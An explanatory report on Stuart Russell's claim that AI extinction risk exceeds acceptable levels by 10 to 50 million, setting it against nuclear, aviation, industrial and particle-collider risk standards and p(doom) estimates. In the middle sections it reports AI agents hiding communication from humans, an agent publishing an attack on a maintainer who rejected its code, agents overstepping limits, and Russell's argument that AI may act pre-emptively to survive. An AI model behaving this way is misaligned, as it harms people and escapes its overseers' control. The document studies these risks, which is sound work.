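# Stuart Russell's claim that AI risk exceeds acceptable levels by a factor of 10 to 50 million

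## What Russell said in New Delhi

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that companies are building artificial intelligence at far higher risk than society would tolerate from any other technology. In a talk in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, he compared the catastrophic risk that society would accept from a technology with the estimated risk of current AI development. The Indian business newspaper Mint reported him as saying that the two are "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

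Russell meant a factor of 10 million to 50 million. The phrase could literally mean a range starting at ten, but The New World, a British weekly, had already reported that he put the gap at a factor of 10 million. He probably divided an estimated 10% to 50% chance of human extinction by an acceptable chance of 1 in 100 million.

Russell, who was born in Britain, has studied AI for more than 40 years. Many of the people now building it learned the subject from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) dates the book to 1995 and ranks it among the most authoritative in the field. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley that promotes "provably beneficial" systems, meaning systems whose good behaviour engineers could demonstrate.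 He is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a scientific and professional society with several thousand members. The association co-hosted the New Delhi event, so Russell spoke there partly as a host with a cause to advance.

### A side event about safety

The event was AI Safety Connect Day, run by AI Safety Connect, an organisation that brings governments, companies and researchers together on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It meets every six months, at each international AI summit and around the UN General Assembly. Co-founder Nicolas Miailhe said it does so because discussions of safety need to happen at a faster pace, in a session that Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) transcribes. The New Delhi event was the third edition. AI Safety Connect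 (2026) described it as a high-level, invitation-only gathering at the Imperial Hotel, alongside the much larger India AI Impact Summit.

About 250 people attended AI Safety Connect in New Delhi. Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, lists nine panel sessions, special addresses, workshops and demonstrations. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, appeared on stage with Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Bengio warned that AI systems would be capable of most human cognitive tasks "in a matter of years, not decades". The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, told the middle powers that they were not "powerless spectators" and together made up most of the world economy. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation supported the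 event, called it irresponsible "on a historical scale" to release AI without regulating its dangers. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services sent representatives to panels on what industry does about safety.

Two of the smaller sessions came close to Russell's subject. One workshop, "Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks", built on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 100 public figures, AI experts and Nobel laureates ask governments to agree on limits that no AI system may cross. Another moved from quantitative risk modelling, which tries to put numbers on AI's dangers, to research on AI that is safe by design. A red line forbids an outcome or a kind of conduct outright, whereas an acceptable level of risk allows some chance of the outcome and limits how large it may be. Russell compares AI risk with an acceptable level, so he needs numbers for both.

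The mood at the main summit was different. The Carnegie Endowment, in its account of the four summits so far, says the first, at Bletchley Park in England, put AI on the agenda as a matter of global significance. The Seoul summit formally included companies in the discussion, and the Paris summit focused more on economic opportunity. The New Delhi summit was larger, with half a million people, and attendees talked about crop yields, public services and jobs. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the same change as a shift in focus from "AI safety" to diffusion, adoption and development. The United States endorsed the summit's declaration, which Brookings took as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance of AI.

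Cyrus Hodes, the other co-founder of AI Safety Connect quoted by ANI, complained that the word safety "keeps missing from the title and, we fear, from the agenda" of such meetings. But *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) disputes the story that India moved away from safety and left frontier risks behind. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, co-chaired the summit's working group on Safe and Trusted AI, and the group's existence supports the paper's argument. It is still fair to say that most visitors to the summit had come to ask what AI could do for them, while Russell made his comparison to a few hundred people who had come to hear about its dangers.

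### The three claims in Mint's report

According to Mint, Russell compared AI risk with acceptable levels, criticised the practice of building capable systems first and adding safety later, and said that governments must impose strict safety requirements.

The claims form a single argument. If the risk is millions of times too high, small repairs to a finished system are unlikely to reduce it enough, and companies that have let it get this high may not fix the problem unless someone makes them. But each claim can also be judged separately. Someone could think the number absurd and still believe that safety belongs in the design from the start, or accept the number and doubt that governments know what to require.

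Only Mint's report includes Russell's remark about the factor. ANI's long dispatch quotes eight other speakers but not Russell. The Manila Times' *"GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts* (2026) also omits him, and it misdates remarks that the Singaporean and Malaysian ministers made on a panel two days later. The exact wording of Russell's comparison therefore rests on one newspaper's record of a spoken sentence. That record is enough to establish roughly what he claimed, but not details such as whether he said "catastrophe" or "extinction" at a given moment.

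### What he said elsewhere that week

Russell spoke several times in New Delhi that February, and his other remarks show that Mint's summary fits positions he was taking in public.

The day before, in an interview with the news agency AFP at the main summit on 17 February, Russell said that governments were allowing private companies to play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this "a total dereliction of duty". Bove reports that Russell believes the worst case of unregulated development is human extinction. Russell added that he had come to India because it helps if each government understands the issue. He also spoke of chief executives who would like to stop but cannot.

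At a separate event run by the broadcaster NDTV, Russell raised the idea behind the comparison, that a society should fix its tolerance for risk in advance. He appealed to governments to examine the risks and "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Read alongside Mint's quotation, this shows that Russell has more than one limit in mind. A chatbot that gives bad advice would fall under a different limit from a system that endangers everyone alive, and the factor of 10 to 50 million concerns only the gravest outcomes.

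He also told NDTV that nobody has yet answered how humanity can keep power forever over entities more powerful than itself, which is his version of a question from Alan Turing, the founder of computer science. In a 1951 lecture, Turing predicted that once machine thinking had begun, it would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Russell said companies are spending enormous sums to build such entities while their chief executives speak of a significant chance of human extinction.

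His complaint about the order in which companies do things has a parallel in another conversation, with the journalist Shoma Chaudhury, which Synapse presents as *Don’t produce superintelligence until you know how to control it* (2026). The title summarizes his argument that companies should know how to control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, before they build it. This is a stricter demand than calling for more safety research alongside development.

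On 20 February, Russell opened a panel of ministers and heads of international bodies that AI Safety Connect held at the main summit. His remarks were short and contained no estimate of risk. According to the transcript in Digital Watch, he divided the work of IASEAI into a technical challenge, how to build systems that operate safely and ethically, and a governance challenge, how to ensure that such systems, "and only those systems", get built. He said that harms cross borders, whether psychological damage to the next generation or the loss of human control altogether, so countries have to coordinate to stop them from originating anywhere. This demands more than strict rules in one country, because a single permissive jurisdiction could expose everyone else to the risk.

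### What kind of risk, and over what period

Russell asked for a level of risk "for each type of consequence," but it is unclear which consequence his own comparison is about, because he refers to three different ones in his public statements.

Extinction risk is the probability that an event or technology kills every human being. Catastrophic risk is the probability of very large harm, including extinction. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which Russell mentioned in his NDTV appearance, was a disaster on a scale that might move governments to regulate, but it did not threaten the human species. Some catastrophes would kill millions and leave billions alive. A society could reasonably set a much lower limit for extinction risk than for the risk of a bad industrial accident, so a limit meant for one is a poor guide to the other.

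Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Unlike the other two, it describes who is in charge and leaves open how many people die. Russell has described more than one way it could end in disaster. In an AFP interview printed by NDTV, he spoke of AI systems taking control and of human civilisation as "collateral damage in that process". On that account, people die as a side effect of whatever the systems are doing. When he returned to New Delhi in November, he described something closer to self-defence. He argued that AI that learns from human behaviour also picks up the human instinct to survive. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he concludes that such systems would have a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat.

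Russell cited smaller, milder cases in February. He told NDTV that some AI systems on Moltbook, a website where such systems talk to one another, had complained of being watched by humans and proposed a language that humans could not follow. Kerala Kaumudi reported his example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, which published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. According to Russell, no human had told the agent to publish the post. By late November, Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) cited agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that had overstepped their limits.

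Such cases are evidence that AI systems do things their developers did not intend, but they are not enough to estimate the probability of extinction. A misbehaving agent that its operators can still switch off has escaped control only temporarily, whereas Russell worries about a loss of control that people could not reverse. Estimating the risk of such a loss from these cases requires further assumptions about how capable AI systems become and how they act outside human control. Mint's report uses the broader term "catastrophic risk", but Russell had applied the figure of 1 in 100 million to extinction. The likely reading of the factor works only if both probabilities being compared are for extinction.

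The acceptable level is the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator or a society is willing to allow. The estimated level is the probability that a person or group assigns to that harm. The factor is the estimated level divided by the acceptable level.

Both levels also need a time period. An annual probability is the chance that something happens in a given year, while a total probability covers a longer period, such as a century or the whole future. The two can differ greatly. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and the years are independent, its chance of going 30 years without a flood is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood. For very small probabilities, multiplying the annual risk by the number of years is close enough, so a risk of 1 in 100 million per year comes to about 1 in a million over a century.

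Regulators usually state an acceptable level of risk per year. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are more often total probabilities, sometimes by a certain date and sometimes with no date. The sentence in Mint gives no time period for either the acceptable level or the estimated risk, and the size of the factor depends on which periods Russell had in mind.

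## How an acceptable level of risk is set

Nobody has set an acceptable level for extinction risk from AI, so Russell bases one on technologies that governments already regulate and on natural hazards. AI companies publish a different kind of limit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most use capability thresholds, which means they apply particular safeguards when a system becomes able to do something dangerous. The thresholds serve as a proxy for risk and do not quantify the likelihood of harm.

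Older industries arrived at numerical levels of acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits much of the groundwork to Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. In 1969 Starr tried to infer acceptable levels from the risks people already ran. He concluded that they accepted roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Extinction by AI would be an imposed risk for almost everyone alive.

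### Nuclear power

In 1954 the US Congress told regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public from reactors, and left them to decide what that meant. For two decades engineers assumed the worst about certain hypothetical accidents and designed against them, without calculating how likely they were. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study used probabilistic risk assessment, which computes the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a plant's parts.

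The regulator's staff had already suggested in 1973 that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In 1976 an expert committee proposed the same frequency for an accident about as bad as a mid-sized airliner crash. The work became somewhat more urgent in 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and in 1986 the NRC adopted the safety goals that still stand.

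Under the NRC's safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to make electricity. The NRC then quantified "no significant risk" with two targets. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should stay below 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should stay below 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Americans' annual risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 at the time, so the target for prompt death was below 5 in 10 million per year.

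The 0.1% figure was a judgement by the NRC, which thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. The NRC added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

Deaths among neighbours are hard to calculate for each plant, so NRC staff use two simpler measures. The chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The chance of a large early release, in which a lot of radioactivity escapes before people nearby can leave, should be below 1 in 100,000. In 1980 the expert committee had proposed 1 in 10,000 for a large fuel melt, partly because it doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that the frequency was far lower, given earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures.

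Targets for new plants are tighter. The American nuclear industry proposed a core-damage goal of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which the NRC applauded in 1990 but declined to make a requirement. The safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set the same figure for future plants in 1999, along with the aim of practically eliminating accidents that could cause large early releases. Designers' own estimates are even lower. Westinghouse estimates the frequency of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at around 2 in 10 million per year, counting only faults inside the plant while it runs at power. GE Hitachi's comparable figure for its ESBWR design is about 2 in 100 million.

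In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell supposes that the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is "one in ten million per year" and infers that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. His meltdown figure is close to what designers calculate for the best recent reactors, but it is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's core-damage goal and 100 times stricter than the IAEA advisers' target for new plants. The New World reported that he used one in a million in Munich. That figure matches a guideline for large releases that the NRC proposed in 1986. NRC staff later gave up trying to define exactly what the guideline meant.

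None of these numbers is a legal limit in the United States. In a policy paper, the NRC reserved its safety goals for generic use, not specific licensing decisions. Its new rule for advanced reactors, finalised in March 2026, lets applicants propose their own measures of overall risk. Replying to comments on that rule, the NRC (2026) wrote that "no single regulatory requirement governs" whether a plant is safe enough.

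The starting point matters because Russell gets his extinction limit by making the meltdown figure 10 to 100 times stricter. The same adjustment to the NRC's actual goal of 1 in 10,000 would give an acceptable extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year, which few people would find reassuring. The problem is the adjustment, since a factor of 10 or 100 is very small for the difference between a ruined reactor and the death of everyone.

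Five large commercial reactors have suffered core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 6,700 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. Either figure is worse than the NRC's goal, and over 1,000 times worse than one in ten million. Five melts are too few to give a precise rate, and because they happened in older designs, they are weak evidence about an AP1000. But they do show that societies have lived with a meltdown risk higher than one in ten million.

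The calculated figures also leave out some risks. When the NRC issued a trial version of its goals in 1983, it excluded sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk. A low risk estimate covers only the failures that engineers knew how to model, whereas the harm that worries Russell would come from an AI system acting on its own aims.

### Airliners

Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year is stricter than the aviation standard of one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites, allows that probability for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. An aircraft in the air for all 8,760 hours of a year would face such a failure with a probability of about 1 in 114,000. Russell's limit is equivalent to about 1 in 900 billion per hour.

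*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) traces the aviation number to a consensus among experts, and the European regulator's guidance explains the arithmetic. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had happened about once per million flight hours. About a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and divided by 100 to get a limit of one per billion flight hours for each. At that rate, new aircraft should have no more serious accidents from system failures than older aircraft did.

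This method needs an accident record to start from. It also sets a limit for each separate failure, so the total risk the standard tolerates is about 100 times that limit. A limit on extinction risk would instead have to cover all the world's AI developers together. If ten companies shared Russell's 1 in 100 million equally, each would be allowed a risk of only 1 in a billion.

### Individual risk and mass deaths

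Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, has the most explicit scheme. HSE first published it for nuclear power stations, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor. According to HSE, some experts opposed publication because they thought public discussion of the numbers would only provoke objections to things that didn't really bother people.

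HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 guide to the scheme, sorts risks into three regions. HSE treats a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It tolerates a risk in the middle region if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom region are so small that HSE would not usually require further reductions. For a member of the public, the top region begins at an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and the bottom region lies below 1 in a million. For workers, the top region begins at 1 in 1,000. HSE compares the 1 in a million figure with a background risk of death from all causes of about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime.

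Those limits concern one person's chance of dying and don't depend on how many others die at the same moment. Extinction risk can therefore look trivial when judged against them. An annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million adds 1 in 100 million to each person's annual risk of death, a hundredth of what HSE regards as broadly acceptable. Even an annual extinction risk of 1 in a million would be at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region. The NRC's health objectives likewise limit the risk to the average person living near a plant, regardless of how many people live there.

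HSE therefore has a second criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex next to a housing estate.

To extend a criterion like this to other death tolls, engineers draw a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill N or more people, both in powers of ten. The limit is a line that slopes downward, because people tolerate large accidents less often than small ones. If the tolerated frequency falls in proportion to deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often. A steeper line is stricter about large accidents, and Risktec's *Societal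 risk criteria*, a consultancy's guide to such limits, notes that it favours designs with less potential for mass deaths. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have used a line that allows an accident with ten times the deaths to happen a hundredth as often.

Regulators do not agree on the slope, and Risktec describes the variation between them as especially wide. In 1980, American nuclear advisers proposed a nearly proportional weighting. They would raise the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so 100 deaths in one accident would count as much as about 250 separate deaths.

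### Stretching the curve to extinction

The HSE criterion makes it possible to work out what a limit on extinction would be if the line simply carried on. Take the proportional slope and a world population of 8.2 billion:

- The known point is 50 deaths at a frequency of 1/5,000, or 0.0002 per year.
- Extinction means 8.2 billion deaths, which is 164 million times as many.
- Dividing 0.0002 by 164 million gives about 1.2 × 10⁻¹², or roughly 1 in 820 billion per year.

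That is roughly 1 in a trillion (10¹²). Russell's 1 in 100 million is about 8,200 times more permissive. The advisers' exponent of 1.2 would lower the limit to about 1 in 36 trillion, and the Dutch slope would lower it to about 1 in 10²⁰. A line from the HSE point to Russell's number would have to be much flatter than any of these, with the tolerated frequency falling by a factor of only about 3.3 for each tenfold rise in deaths.

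Ordinary industrial rules, taken literally, imply a limit far stricter than 1 in 100 million per year, which a critic who finds that figure absurdly strict has to address. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths, the average over a very large number of hypothetical years. At 1 in 100 million per year and 8.2 billion people, that is 82 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.01 at the HSE limit for an accident with exactly 50 deaths. The figure of 82 is only an average, because nobody would die in nearly all of those years and everybody would die in one.

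The calculation still deserves some suspicion, because extending HSE's criterion to human extinction means extrapolating across eight powers of ten from a single political decision. That decision concerned Canvey Island, on the Thames in Essex, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to a residential population. Parliament received reports on the danger, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the resulting figures apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not hold even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

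HSE has not treated the line as a hard limit either. In the 2000s, it estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites were above it, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which advises inspectors of such sites, states that current policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. A per-site limit also permits more total risk than it appears to. If all 1,400 sites were exactly on the line, Britain could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years.

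A deeper problem with treating extinction as 8.2 billion ordinary deaths is that nobody would be left to rebuild or tighten the rules, as survivors can after an industrial disaster. Extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. Moral philosophers dispute how much those future lives should count, and safety engineers cannot settle the question, but anyone who gives them weight will want a stricter limit than the proportional line. HSE leaves room for refusing a risk altogether, observing that society rejects some hazards because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". However, a limit of 1 in a trillion per year may be far below the natural risk of extinction, and it is hard to see why a technology with large benefits should have to pose less risk than nature already does.

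### Precedents for risking everyone

The atomic bomb project offers a precedent for setting a limit on the risk of destroying the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the bomb's design, suggested that an explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn off the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million. According to Buck's account, it was slightly lower.

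Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, later insisted that the bomb could never have ignited the atmosphere, and a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. Compton's figure of three in a million was a poor estimate of the risk, but it is interesting as a limit. It applied to a single event and equals the total risk that Russell's annual limit would allow over 300 years. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1942, it meant roughly 6,900 expected deaths. Compton was also deciding during a war against an enemy he believed might get the bomb first.

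Physicists made a more careful argument about the risk from particle colliders. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Wit Busza and three other physicists reviewed the danger for the collider's laboratory and argued from theory that the scenario was not credible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. At CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used astronomical evidence to put an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of catastrophe.

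Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued in a 2004 paper that this second number was much less reassuring than it sounded. With 6 billion people then alive, it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment with that many expected deaths from an ordinary hazard. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with policy on radiation hazards, the risk of destroying the Earth should be no higher than about 1 in 10 billion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. He thought there was a respectable case for a bound many times smaller. He accepted that the physicists also had theoretical arguments for safety, but objected to treating the empirical bound as sufficient by itself.

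Kent's criticism applies almost unchanged to Russell, who proposes as acceptable, every year, half the probability that Kent found too high for an entire experiment. But the two agree about procedure. Kent wanted people to settle the acceptable level of risk before anyone built the machine, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. When CERN opened the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, its safety panel again relied on cosmic rays and concluded that there was no danger, but did not say what level of danger would have been too high.

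### The case for 1 in 100 million

Russell also reaches his number by comparing AI with natural hazards, which is a better basis than meltdowns. In December 2025 testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, he said that the risk from AI should be "comparable or better than the background risk" from asteroids and other natural hazards. He put the level that humanity would accept at closer to 1 in 100 million per year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. This figure is annual, whereas the sentence in Mint gives no time period.

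The asteroid figure is about right. The object that struck Mexico 66 million years ago and ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres across. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the long-run average chance of an impact by an asteroid at least that large at 1 in 1.5 million per century, or 1 in 150 million per year. It is uncertain whether such an impact would kill every human being. The risk today is lower than that average, because astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids this large near the Earth's orbit and none of them is due to hit within a century.

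Asteroids are only part of the natural extinction risk, which also includes supervolcanoes, exploding stars and hazards that nobody has thought of. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the total natural risk from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual probability of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true probability is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, so a higher annual probability is unlikely. The same reasoning applied to the genus *Homo*, which has survived for about 2 million years, gives a likely upper limit of 1 in 870,000 per year.

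These are upper bounds, and the actual risk could be much lower. Humans would have had a 98% chance of surviving 200,000 years if the annual risk were 1 in 10 million, and a 99.8% chance if it were 1 in 100 million, so we can't tell from our survival so far which is closer to the truth. The fossil record is therefore consistent with Russell's figure but doesn't confirm it. Someone who set the limit at the highest natural risk compatible with the evidence could defend a number about 100 times higher.

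Russell's standard sets the acceptable risk from AI equal to the natural background risk, which would let AI double the risk of extinction. Comparing the two has precedent, since HSE favours F-N curves partly because they allow a comparison between man-made accidents and the natural disasters that society has to live with. The NRC, however, allows a reactor only a thousandth of the background risk. If natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million per year, the same fraction would limit AI to 1 in 100 billion per year.

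The table shows what several of these rules would imply for extinction, with expected deaths for a population of 8.2 billion.

| Starting point | Annual limit on extinction | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's broadly acceptable risk to an individual | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| NRC's objective for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million | 4,100 |
| Russell's asteroid comparison | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
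| Kent's comparison with radiation policy | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| A thousandth of Russell's background figure | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, in proportion to deaths | 1 in 820 billion | 0.01 |

Russell's limit is stricter than the rules that protect individuals but looser than those that account for how many people die together. It is a defensible round figure, though it may be lenient for his purposes. Choosing another row of the table could reasonably loosen the limit by a factor of 100, or tighten it by that much or more.

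Russell's number is his own judgement of what the human race would accept, and no public process produced it. By contrast, ministers took responsibility for the risk at Canvey Island after Parliament had discussed it, and the NRC spent years on drafts, public comment and a trial period. *Bounding the Black Box* calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, arguing that engineers cannot settle them and companies should not certify their own. The proposal covers uses such as emergency response and clinical triage, where a failure would at least leave a record to learn from.

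## Where the estimates of AI extinction risk come from

The other number in Russell's comparison, a 10% to 50% chance of extinction, comes from people's judgments of how likely disaster is, not from a model of how AI systems fail. AI researchers call this figure p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use it to mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Using an estimate that includes these milder outcomes makes the gap between Russell's acceptable risk and the actual risk of extinction look bigger than it is.

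Russell relies heavily on what AI companies' leaders say. In 2025 he said even the chief executives in the AI race accept that whoever wins has "a significant probability of causing human extinction". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the remark among estimates by other researchers. Some executives have said roughly that, but others have been vaguer.

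### What the executives and scientists said

These are the statements behind the most familiar figures:

| Person | Date | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | Not stated |
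| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Elon Musk | March 2025 | 10–20% | Annihilation of humanity | 5–10 years |
| Sundar Pichai | June 2025 | None | The underlying risk is "pretty high" | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |

Only Hinton in 2024 and Musk in 2025 named both extinction and a period.

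Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first gave his range on a podcast. He was counting misuse by people and governments as well as failures of the AI itself. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) two years later, he said he hated the term and gave the 25% in the table, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%. The question was about the destruction of humanity, but his answer could also cover a lasting dictatorship or a terrible war. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities*, he told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the risk of "catastrophic harm" was 10% to 25% if governments fail to regulate AI properly. The summary is weak evidence that he repeated the range, and the figure it reports isn't for extinction.

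Musk has given the same estimate, 10% to 20%, for both kinds of outcome. In Riyadh, while he was raising billions for his AI company, xAI, he spoke only of AI going bad (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). Five months later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the annihilation of humanity, and Musk said 20%, "maybe 10 per cent" (quoted by Reilly in The Spectator).

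Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, should not be listed among people who have given a number. The 10% sometimes attributed to him is the p(doom) of his interviewer, Lex Fridman, who mentioned it when asking Pichai about the risk. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai replies that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" but that he is optimistic because a serious threat would bring humanity together to address it.

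Hinton shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He gave his extinction estimate to BBC radio in December 2024. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate of the existential risk was above 50%, but that he quotes 10% to 20% to allow for colleagues who think it is lower. His public figure therefore partly reflects other people's opinions. Musk had said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton, so the fact that both give the same range is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

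In 2023 Bengio gave some of the numbers behind his estimate. He put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50%, the chance that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity on a large scale at more than 50%, and the chance of holding off such attacks at perhaps 50%. Multiplying the three gives 12.5% if the second is exactly 50%, and 20% if it is 80%. Bengio has since told Fortune that his outlook has improved "by a big margin" because of his own research on safer systems (Goldman, 2026), so the 2023 figure is out of date.

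Among these five people, only Hinton's unadjusted estimate reaches the 50% at the top of Russell's range. Outside this group, Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, gave a 50% chance in 2024 of AI "wiping us all out" over an undefined period. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years before.

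Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, distinguished between outcomes more carefully than most. In 2023 he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. Someone could accurately quote either number as his p(doom), but neither is a probability of extinction, because both include outcomes in which some people survive.

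### Surveys of AI researchers

Famous people who volunteer estimates of extinction risk are a poor sample, since those who think the risk is negligible have little reason to publicize that view. AI Impacts, a research group in California, avoids part of this problem by writing to everyone who has recently published at the leading AI conferences. In its largest survey, in October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, about 15% of those contacted.

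The survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question:

- For future AI advances in general, with no time limit, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.
- For AI advances within the next 100 years, the median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%.
- For humans' inability to control advanced AI systems, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

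The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The third result is strange because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism seems to make the disaster feel more likely. Wording also affected the researchers' other forecasts. Their median date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

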